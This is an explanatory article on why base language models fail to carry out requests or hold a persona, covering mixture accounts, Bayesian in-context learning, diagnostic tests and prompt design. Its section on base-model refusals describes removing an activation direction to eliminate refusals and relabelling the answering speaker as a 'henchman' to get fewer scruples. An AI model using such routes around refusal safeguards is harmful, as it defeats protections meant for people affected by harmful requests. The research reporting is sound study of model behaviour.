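# Why pre-trained language models fail to follow complex instructions and keep a consistent persona

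## What a pre-trained model does with a request

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as pre-trained models, and their developers then train them further to reply reliably to the user. Without that training, a model has no particular tendency to reply. Given a request, it may answer, but it may also add a second request, turn the request into a line in a story, or start an answer in one voice and finish it in another. Some researchers still prefer pre-trained models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) want simulated people who sound as varied as real ones, and they argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that training a model as an assistant removes much of that variety.

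*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the usual names for the stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what follows the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread. A model that has only been pre-trained is a base model. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant, and engineers commonly call the result an instruct model. The paper's thesis is that post-training does this mostly by refining one character that the base model could already produce. A persona is the character whose words the model is producing at a given moment, such as a politician giving a speech, a poster on a forum, a figure in a novel or a helpful AI assistant.

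### Prediction and sampling

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text that someone supplies for the model to continue is the prompt. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, P(next token | all tokens so far). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are most likely to follow, assuming that the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The model therefore continues the prompt as if it were text that somebody might have posted online, and the user's wishes affect the output only as far as the prompt makes a continuation that fulfils them probable.

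The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, repeats for every token in the reply. Decoding parameters control the draw. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens already in the text.

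Once a model samples a token, that token becomes part of the text the model continues, just like the words the user typed. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a model that has so far sampled "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and ordinary knowledge are enough to predict the next word. But if the model happens to sample "sentient", that one word introduces a writer nobody asked for, and predicting the rest well requires guessing what else a person with that belief would write.

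### The moon-landing request

A pre-trained model may respond to a request by writing more requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with added training on instructions, and compared the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The others were for explanations of relativity, the big bang theory and evolution, also for a six-year-old, and one kept the limit of a few sentences. InstructGPT produced a single sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures.

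GPT-3's four lines are coherent and grammatical, suit the right audience, and cover related topics. Press reports at the time did not all describe the failure correctly. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 might *explain* gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, correctly reports that GPT-3 wrote similar requests. The difference matters for diagnosis because a model that explains gravity in reply to a question about the moon has gone wrong on the topic, while a model that writes another request has continued a different sort of document from the one the user had in mind.

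Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained the reason to Axios: "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On the web, a bare line like the moon-landing prompt presumably often appears on a worksheet or in a list of essay topics, where the next line is another exercise. The sample shows this type of failure clearly, but OpenAI picked it to introduce a product, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed this way.

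### A sum over kinds of document

Leike's remark can take a more exact form. Suppose that a prompt could have come from several kinds of document. The chance of any continuation is then a sum with one term for each kind, namely the chance that the prompt comes from that kind, times the chance of the continuation within it:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(continuation | kind, prompt)

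The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They start from a bare request such as OpenAI's. The middle columns show the effect of adding "Q:" before the request and "A:" after it, assuming these markers are twenty times more likely to appear in a question with its answer than in either of the other kinds of text.

| Kind of document | Share, bare request | Relative chance of "Q:" and "A:" | Share, with markers | Chance of an answer within this kind |
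|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of exercises | 0.6 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Question with answer | 0.3 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Story | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

For the bare request, the chance that an answer comes next is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.30. The markers change the shares according to Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Multiplying each share by the relative chance of the markers gives 0.6, 6 and 0.1, and dividing each result by their total, 6.7, gives the new shares. The second kind's share rises from 0.3 to about 0.90, which raises the chance of an answer to about 0.81.

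The network and its information about the moon are the same in both cases, and only the prompt differs. If this account is roughly right, it has two practical consequences. First, a prompt works only some of the time, so a single run is weak evidence of how good it is. With these numbers, the bare request gets an answer three times in ten, and the improved prompt still fails about one time in five. Second, emphasis may not help. "Please explain the moon landing very clearly" is almost as likely to appear on a worksheet as the plain version, and words that fit every kind of document equally well don't change the shares. Text changes them when it is common in the wanted kind of document and rare in the others. The starting shares also depend on what the model saw in training. Developers may end pre-training with a phase on selected data, known as mid-training. If that data includes many questions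 with answers, a bare request will start with better odds of getting an answer than it did with GPT-3.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this reasoning for a special case. In-context learning is a model's adjustment to worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the network. In the paper's illustration, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". The paper writes the prediction as the same sum, with "concepts" in place of kinds of document. After n examples, a wrong concept's share relative to the right one's has changed by a factor of exp(n·r). Here r is the logarithm of a ratio, divided by n, and the ratio is the prompt's probability under the wrong concept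 over its probability under the right one. If r settles below zero for every wrong concept as examples are added, the wrong concepts' shares shrink exponentially and the right concept dominates the sum. As a hypothetical case, if each example were three times as likely under the right concept, five examples would multiply the odds in its favour by 3⁵, or 243.

The proof needs rather strong conditions. The training text has to come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between unobserved states and emit tokens, and the language model has to fit that text exactly. Xie and colleagues also assume that the separator between examples is not much more likely under one concept than under another. The "Q:" and "A:" in the table deliberately break that condition, since they help only because one kind of document favours them, so the table relies on Bayes's rule,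 not on the theorem. Small experiments by Xie and colleagues agree with the proof. Networks trained on a synthetic dataset learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the dataset containing hidden concepts.

### The same sum over speakers

Kang and colleagues write the sum over the possible states of a speaker (emotions, beliefs and goals) rather than over kinds of document. Generating a line of dialogue then amounts to choosing a speaker who fits the conversation so far and choosing something that speaker would say. A few lines of conversation fit many different speakers, so the distribution over speakers stays wide and the output varies. A short list of traits does not solve this, because two runs from the same description may still add details that contradict each other. Kang and colleagues do not consider this a model error, since both resulting speakers match the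 description.

In the moon-landing example, GPT-3 stayed in character. Someone who writes "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" on a worksheet is setting exercises, and GPT-3 kept writing as that person. To carry out a request, a model has to switch at the right point from the speaker who asks to one who answers, whereas keeping a persona requires it to stay with the same speaker even where the text gives an opening for another. Both depend on which speaker the preceding text makes probable, so the two failures tend to have the same causes, and some of the same remedies help with both.

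The best-known statement of this idea is the essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022), which distinguishes the simulator from the simulacra. The simulator is the trained model, a general rule for continuing text, and the simulacra are the characters and things that appear in the text. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which apply equally to two people with opposite goals and to a rock. A character may pursue an aim with some skill, but the model is not tied to that character, which can vanish and be replaced if the scene changes. Training rewarded accurate next-token prediction rather than a lasting persona as such, and in many documents the scene does change.

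Shanahan and colleagues adopt this vocabulary but compare a dialogue system built on a language model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Many characters are possible at the start, and each line narrows the distribution over them. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks the system to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. At the end, the system names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that also fits, because each answer only narrowed the set of candidates and no object was fixed at the start. Similarly, when a prompt sketches a persona in two sentences, most of the persona's biography does not exist until sampling produces it.

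Andreas built a toy case to study how a network could come to track speakers when nobody tells it who wrote what. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author and no byline. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third, close to the equal shares in the encyclopedia. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state at the start to the average for the first type, 89% of the network's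 output consisted of propositions that type believes.

So a network can pick up a hidden author from prediction alone, at least when the data contains nothing else to find. Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at an extreme value made the generated reviews favourable or hostile. The unit captures only one attitude of an author, which is much less than a whole character.

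The evidence for current models is less direct. Kang and colleagues took seven open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each in a base and an instruct version, and gave them conversations from five collections. They compared how predictable the human speaker's actual next turn was under each model with how predictable the model's own output was. For the base models, the two were nearly equal. For the instruct models, their own output was very predictable and the human text much less so. We would expect this if base models preserve the variation among human speakers and post-training narrows it, but it does not establish that the network internally sorts its predictions by speaker.

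### How literally to take the account

The mixture account is an interpretation of how these models behave. Nobody has observed a large language model listing the possible documents, assigning each a share and adding up the products. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour and explicitly take no position on whether the network represents its simulacra at all. Real output is also less coherent than the account suggests. Andreas quotes a passage in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child. The passage came from a version of GPT-3 that had already had some training on instructions. A sum over coherent authors should very rarely produce such a contradiction.

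A more technical objection is to the claim that the model's learning is Bayesian. Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested large language models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that the models violate it. For example, suppose a model has read ten coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next. It then generates the eleventh toss itself and predicts the twelfth, and this is repeated many times from the same ten tosses. A Bayesian learner's predictions for the twelfth toss must average 0.7, because tosses it made up contain no new information about the coin. If the average differs, the model is not weighing a fixed set of hypotheses by Bayes's rule.

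This matters because a model writing at length continually takes its own output as input. If it were a true mixture over fixed speakers, its own output would leave each speaker's share unchanged on average, and each run would tend to settle on one speaker and stay there. Such a mixture would not, from its own text, drift regularly away from the starting character in the same direction run after run. A simple sum over speakers therefore does not fully describe a model that drifts this way.

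Some evidence does support the Bayesian account, though it comes from much more controlled settings. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a network trained on synthetic numerical tasks came very close to the ideal Bayesian prediction on 1,000 test prompts, with an average squared difference below 0.01. Both findings can be true, since this one concerns small networks trained on a known mixture and the other concerns large models trained on the web. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) is about right that the result of Xie and colleagues is "not a theorem that arbitrary natural-language prompts implement Bayesian inference". Researchers still build on the idea, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models in practical use.

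For someone writing prompts, the dispute mostly affects how much to trust the arithmetic. "Q:" and "A:" should make an answer more likely because the model has learned which texts contain them, whether or not the network updates exactly as Bayes's rule prescribes. The size of the increase has to be measured on the model in question.

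## Finding out why a request was not carried out

When a base model fails to carry out a request, its output usually gives a good clue to the kind of document it was continuing. GPT-3's list of explanations for six-year-olds, for example, was recognisably a worksheet. The easiest way to start is therefore to read several outputs and think of where such text might appear. Reading won't show whether the model could have done the task, so a few simple tests are also needed. How to interpret the results depends on the model's training, because many models released as "base" have already been trained on a lot of instructions with answers.

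### Seven symptoms

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) list four things that base models tend to do with a question: repeat it, add more questions, add context to it, or answer it in a way that people don't find useful. Three other failures are copying an example from the prompt, running on into the other speaker's turn in the dialogue, and looping. The table shows invented outputs, each continuing the question "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?"

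| Symptom | What the model writes next | What it may be continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?" | A page with the question as its title and again as its first line |
| Adds questions | "Why do some trees stay green? Why do birds fly south?" | A quiz or worksheet |
| Adds context | "My daughter asked me this on the way to school and I had no idea." | A forum post |
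| Answers in a poor form | "chlorophyll mostly, depends on the tree, look it up" | A hasty reply on a forum |
| Copies an example (the prompt began with one about the sea) | "The sea is salty because rivers carry dissolved salts into it." | A text that repeats its own entries |
| Runs on | "The green pigment breaks down and the leaf makes a red one. Pupil: So why are pines green?" | A transcript of a lesson |
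| Loops | "Leaves turn red because leaves turn red because leaves turn red because" | Its own last few words |

When a prompt is only a question, the model often continues it as the asker's own text, as in the moon-landing example, by repeating the question, adding others or adding context. The same can happen when the template, the fixed text around a request that marks who is speaking, is a bad match for the model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave Google's base model Gemma 2 9B requests in the template that its chat version uses, and the base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. They got usable output after small changes, such as adding colons and labelling the second speaker "assistant" rather than "model".

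A poor answer is a different case. The model is writing as someone who answers the question, but the question doesn't indicate what kind of writer that is. Many answers online are hasty or rambling, and the model may produce one like them. The prompt needs to indicate what form the answer should take, and stating the question more clearly won't do that.

Models copy examples from a prompt because of the same ability that makes the examples useful. Examples make similar text more probable, and an exact copy is the most similar text possible. The risk is probably greatest when the new request looks unlike any of the examples, because the model then has no obvious way to apply their pattern.

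Running on past the answer is also ordinary prediction. Turns follow one another in a transcript, so a base model that has finished an answer goes on to write the next question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes this as expected behaviour and reports it in recent base models. Post-training teaches an instruct model to end its turn with a special token, and the program stops sampling when that token appears. With a base model, the program has to cut the text at a stop string, such as the label "Pupil:", and the answer before the cut may be perfectly good.

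When a model starts repeating itself, each repetition makes the text look more like a repetitive document, which makes another repetition more likely. A low temperature makes this worse. A repetition penalty helps, but it also penalizes words that a good answer has to use several times.

Several of these failures can occur together. In *The Base Model Problem Nobody Warns You About*, Gerald Teeple (2026) describes the day he replaced the instruct model in ANIMA, a system he is building to keep its own beliefs and observations over time, with a base model. At first the model looped, producing endless variations on the thought that it was a machine but sometimes felt like more. Later, when he typed a greeting that began with "Hi", the model copied word for word one of the prompt's examples of how to use a web search tool. The software around the model ran this as a real search, so Teeple's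 greeting got a reply about the population of Switzerland. After he fixed the copying, the model answered a greeting with "Good to see you again" run together with a stray formatting mark and the start of an invented next turn. It also failed to stay in character when he asked the system about itself, ignoring ANIMA's description and giving a stock denial that it was alive.

Teeple went back to the instruct model after one day but kept the repetition penalty, the stop strings and the other repairs. He doesn't name the model, and his account is one person's report with no counts, so it can't show how common these problems are. He also switched models but kept a prompt written for an instruct model, which is a severe test. His explanation for the loop, that the web is full of text about AI systems reflecting on themselves, is plausible, but he didn't test it.

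He concludes that a base model works with abstract descriptions but copies concrete examples verbatim. That seems too general, since researchers routinely get base models to answer by giving them examples. The model may have copied ANIMA's examples because they showed searches, while the text it had to continue was a greeting. A few examples of greetings with replies would have set a pattern that the new text fitted.

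### Telling inability from misreading

When a model does not carry out a request, it may be unable to do the task, or it may have misread the prompt, meaning that it could do the task but continued the wrong kind of document. More work on the prompt can help only with misreading. Four tests help to tell the two apart: running the prompt many times, adding demonstrations, scoring the correct answer directly, and changing the template.

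If a prompt gets an answer three times in ten, ten independent runs have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one answer. Repeated failure doesn't show that a prompt never works. Even after 20 failures in 20 independent runs, the true success rate could still be up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

It helps to count separately how many outputs attempt an answer and how many of those are right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, did this with 500 competition maths problems. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output was an answer at all, regardless of quality, and separately measured whether any of eight attempts was correct. If six of 20 outputs attempt an answer and five of those six are right, the model can do the task and the prompt is at fault. If all 20 attempt an answer and every one is wrong, the prompt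 is eliciting answers as intended and the model probably lacks the ability. When there are few possible answers, however, one correct answer among many attempts is very weak evidence of ability. Random guessing on a question with four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries.

Demonstrations, or worked examples in the prompt, show the model that an answer comes next and what it should look like, but teach it little about the task. If the model succeeds after two or three demonstrations are added, it had failed mostly because it misread the request.

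*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses demonstrations for this purpose. The paper compares how well base and instruct models sample from a stated distribution, and a base model could fail that test simply by not following the instruction. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B therefore received three question-and-answer pairs before the test question, while the instruct version received only the question. For a variant that asked for a list of 20 draws, the base model received one example. The paper scored the lists by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities (0 if they match, 1 if they don't overlap). The base model came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five, so it had evidently followed the instruction to write a list.

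A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because demonstrations can also make a model perform worse. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with and without eight demonstrations. The demonstrations raised the score of a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters from 56.71% to 73.92%, but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B's base version from 97.65% to 92.95%.

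**Scoring the answer.** Someone with access to the model's probabilities needn't wait for the answer to turn up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × …

After the bare question "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.004 and "Sydney" 0.001, with most of the remaining probability on further quiz questions. "Canberra" is still four times as likely as "Sydney", even though "Sydney" is probably the more common word on the web. This suggests that the model has the information and the prompt fails to bring it out. The answers compared must be of similar length, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 0.001.

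In a similar but larger test, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token given the text before it. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In an answer about dog breeds, the two models' choices matched on the key word "Chihuahua". Their choices differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However" and "Thank", and more often at the start of an answer than later.

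The high agreement shows that the base model can continue an answer, but not that it would have started one, because at every position it was given the chat model's preceding words. Lin and colleagues report that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to get fluent answers from untuned models. This observation led to URIAL, their prompt of three restyled examples. A quick version of the test is therefore to write the first few words of the answer and let the model continue. If it then answers correctly, its only problem was starting the answer.

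A model that fails with one template may succeed with another, so trying a second template can help show whether the first one caused the failure. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised for maths, on five sets of maths problems. It averaged 38.2% with only the question, 26.5% with the Qwen chat template and 23.8% with four worked examples. It averaged 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant.

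Chat markers often cause trouble because a base model may never have been trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish when given requests in chat format, so the experiment had to use plain prompts that began with an instruction to answer the question that followed. Kissane and colleagues, however, used the Qwen chat template without difficulty on an earlier and smaller base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The template therefore needs testing on each model, even within one family.

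The scoring program may also cause a score of zero. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI added chat markers to the instruction data they used late in the training of their open model Olmo 3. The model then scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 for a version trained on the same data without markers. When the same template was written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to answer parsing, because the model kept writing the markers in its output, which interfered with extracting its answers. Reading ten raw outputs would have revealed this much sooner than further tests.

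Correct answers need checking too, because the model may have memorized the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked for this by using base models' tendency to keep writing after they answer. The experiment gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, switched off the stop strings and the end-of-text signal, and let each model write until it reached the length limit. It then searched the text after the answer for other items from the same test, counting only complete matches of both question and reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test items and 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%, respectively.

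When the paper marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. This correction is very harsh, since the model might have solved many of those problems anyway. Leaked items also don't always raise a score. The Olmo 3 team found all of GSM8K in its own late training data, and the model did slightly better after they removed it. Still, a freshly written problem is better evidence of ability than one from a well-known test.

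### When base models score higher

Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion parameters to about a trillion, with their instruct versions. With no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), seven of the eight base models did better on GSM8K. With eight examples, the base model did better in four pairs and the instruct model in the other four. These results might seem to contradict the idea that base models are the ones that struggle with requests. The table shows four of the pairs.

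| Model | Instruct, no examples | Base, no examples | Instruct, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93 | 97.65 | 96.06 | 92.95 |
| Llama-3B | 61.86 | 56.71 | 81.27 | 73.92 |

The largest gap, 32.67 points for Llama3-70B, shrinks to 3.86 with eight examples. Llama-3B is the exception because its instruct version is ahead in both settings.

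The figures are Pass@20 scores, the percentage of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts, but the base and instruct models made their attempts in different ways. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues started each attempt with a different one of the most likely first tokens. For the instruct models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that most of the samples were probably near copies of each other. The instruct models therefore had not many more than one chance at each problem, while the base models had something like 20, and extra chances can raise the score greatly. If all problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that was right only 11% of the time would still solve 90% of the problems at least once in 20 tries.

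The instruct models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models could write freely. A small helper model then picked out the first answer in the base models' text and ignored any other questions and answers. This corrected for running on past the first answer, one of the main symptoms, before scoring began.

The scores give some reason to suspect the format. Without examples, the instruct versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, although they differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. A shared difficulty with the prompt or answer format might explain such similar low scores better than differences in ability would. With eight examples, all four scored above 95%, so by the test of adding demonstrations, they were able to do these problems.

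The rest of the evidence is mixed. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base versions scored higher than the instruct versions in six of eight pairs when the prompts contained no examples. But two unrelated base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical results in six of the seven problem categories, which looks like a mistake in the table. On the harder Math-500 problems, Qwen3-14B's base version scored 10.8 points higher than its instruct version with one grading program and 0.8 points higher with another. Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claim about instruction tuning, the training on pairs of requests and good answers, and they leave the use of identical sampling methods to future work.

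The study shows that large base models can often reach the right answer to a school maths problem without any examples, if they get 20 attempts and someone tidies up the output. If such a model fails on a single attempt at a similar problem, misreading is the first thing to suspect. The study doesn't show that base models follow requests better, or that instruction tuning damages mathematical ability.

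### How "base" is the model?

Not every model released as "base" has seen only ordinary text, as Liu and colleagues showed by counting how often models attempted an answer. The Qwen2.5 models they tested attempted one every time when given questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often of all the models, so they call it "nearly pure". The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models did best without one.

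Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. They point out that Alibaba used question-and-answer data from its chat models to pre-train Qwen2.5-Math. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data they were pre-trained on, and warns that these models may not be representative of base models in general. If a Qwen2.5 model fails on a question without a template, the cause is therefore probably not a missing signal that an answer should follow, and adding a template may make things worse.

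Olmo 3's documentation lists its training data. After the main phase of pre-training, the model goes through mid-training on 100 billion tokens. Of these, 1.1% come from Tülu 3, a collection of requests and answers made for instruction tuning, and 5.0% from Flan, an older collection of tasks written as instructions. Another 13.9% are synthetic questions with answers, and about 8.3% are worked reasoning. Although the developers call the resulting model Olmo 3 Base, more than a quarter of its mid-training text has the form of a problem or request followed by a response.

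A trial supported including instructions and worked reasoning in the mixture. With the total amount of data held constant, the mixture that included them scored higher than the one without on every group of tests for the base model, averaging 50.7 against 48.8. *Olmo 3* also reports that, after the bad results with chat markers, the developers separated the messages from Tülu 3 with only a blank line. A request followed by a blank line is therefore a sensible format to try before anything more elaborate when prompting this model.

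*FineInstructions* (2026) takes the mixing further. It turns ordinary documents into requests with answers, about three pairs per document, and pre-trains models with 1.8 billion parameters only on these pairs. Each pair consists of the word "Instruction:" with a request and the word "Answer:" with a reply. The models learn only by predicting the next token, so they count as base models under the usual definition, even though all their training documents are requests with answers.

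Some developers now release a model saved before it trained on any instruction data. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* (2026), most "base" releases have trained on some. Alongside its ordinary base model, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, the company released TrueBase, a version saved after 10 trillion tokens, which it says included no instruction data. Arcee AI has an interest in setting its product apart from other companies' models, but the evidence on Qwen and Olmo also supports its claim about them. TrueBase probably didn't train only on human writing, though. Arcee AI's partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full run, and only 7 trillion tokens of training came after TrueBase was saved, so TrueBase must have trained on some synthetic text if the company used all of it.

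If the documentation doesn't cover this, a rough check is to give the model a few dozen questions of different kinds on their own, without a template, and count how many outputs attempt an answer. A high count suggests that the model was trained on many questions with answers, but it doesn't show that the model will follow a longer instruction.

Refusals are another sign that a base model can already respond as an assistant, and they are easy to misdiagnose. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted only outputs that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they may have missed refusals worded differently. The exact rates deserve little weight because the study covered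 only three base models and small edits to the prompt changed the outputs a lot.

Two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its refusals. Kissane and colleagues also examined the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In both models they found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base version, which suggests that post-training strengthened something already present.

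The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. ChatGPT's output on the web therefore can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction did not stop them. A comment under the post reports a similar check on Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests when they were given in a plain "User" and "Assistant" template. When the prompt first described a conversation between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

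If a base model writes "I cannot do that", the sentence may reveal very little about what the model can do, because it may only be what an assistant would be likely to say at that point. Another comment under the post suggests that a base model would write a "henchman" with far fewer scruples than an "assistant". So when a harmless request gets a refusal, it is worth changing the second speaker's label and rerunning the prompt before deciding that the task is beyond the model.

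## Writing a prompt that gets an answer

A base model is most likely to answer a request when the prompt reads like a document in which someone has already been answering requests. Writing such a prompt takes five steps: framing the text as a dialogue, marking the turns, adding demonstrations, setting a stop string and choosing decoding parameters. Most of the measurements behind this advice come from models released between 2021 and 2024, so newer models may need less help or different help.

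### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got base models to act as assistants using only a long prompt. Two of the researchers, both at Anthropic, wrote 14 conversations between people and a fictional AI assistant, totaling about 4,600 words, and placed them before each new request. They wrote the conversations before building any of their tests and did not tune the wording.

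The full text is online as jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless). It begins by introducing a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant, which it describes as polite, honest and practical. Each turn starts with "Human:" or "Assistant:", and a row of dashes separates the conversations. The subjects include salt in pasta water, a physics abstract and a nested Python dictionary. The assistant often asks what the person means before answering. In one conversation, it recites a poem by Yeats and then admits it may have misremembered it.

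The opening paragraph and the labels make a dialogue the most probable kind of document. The variety of subjects makes the model less likely to treat the next request as one about pasta. The label "Human:" is also the stop string.

Askell and colleagues tested how much the prompt's length mattered by asking contractors to choose between replies from pairs of models. The contractors slightly preferred models prompted with all 14 conversations to models of the same size prompted with only one. The study did not include models with no prompt, because they would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop string. It therefore did not measure the gain from the first conversation, which was probably much larger than the gain from the other 13.

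A long prompt can also make a model perform worse. On two tests of Python programming, the 14 conversations lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Parameter counts from 2021 are a poor guide to current models, but it is still worth checking whether a long prompt makes a small model worse. Changes in formatting affected scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, much more than adding or removing the whole prompt did.

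### A complete short prompt

The same method works on a much smaller scale:

1. Begin with a sentence or two that say what the document is, who is speaking and how the answers sound.
2. Put a plain label before each turn and keep it identical throughout. Ordinary words are safer than a chat template's special markers.
3. Add two or three demonstrations on different subjects, each with a correct answer in the form the new answer should take.
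4. End with the new request and the label of the speaker who should answer it, and use the other speaker's label as the stop string.
5. Start with a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of about 1.1.

The table shows an invented prompt for the moon-landing request, which GPT-3 had continued as a worksheet. The right-hand column, read top to bottom with each row on a new line, is the entire prompt.

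| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Frame | Parents often ask the guides at a science museum how to explain things to their children. A guide answers each question in two or three short, true sentences that a child can follow. |
| First question | Parent: Why does it get dark at night? My son is 5. |
| First answer | Guide: The Earth is a giant ball that keeps spinning. When our side faces the Sun, we have day. When our side turns away, it gets dark and we have night. |
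| Second question | Parent: Tell my daughter what a fossil is. She is 7 and likes dinosaurs. |
| Second answer | Guide: When some dinosaurs died, mud covered their bones. Over millions of years, the bones and the mud turned into rock. When people dig up one of those bones, they have found a fossil. |
| New request | Parent: Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. |
| Start of the answer | Guide: |

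The stop string is "Parent:". A length limit is a useful backup in case the model never writes that label. The prompt should end right after its final colon, with no space. In most models the space before a word is part of that word's token, so a trailing space makes the usual next tokens less likely.

The two demonstrations differ in subject and wording but have the same length, audience and tone. If both had been about planets, a model might reasonably continue with a third fact about planets. The frame also gives a reason for a grown-up to ask for a child's explanation, which a bare list of questions and answers would not.

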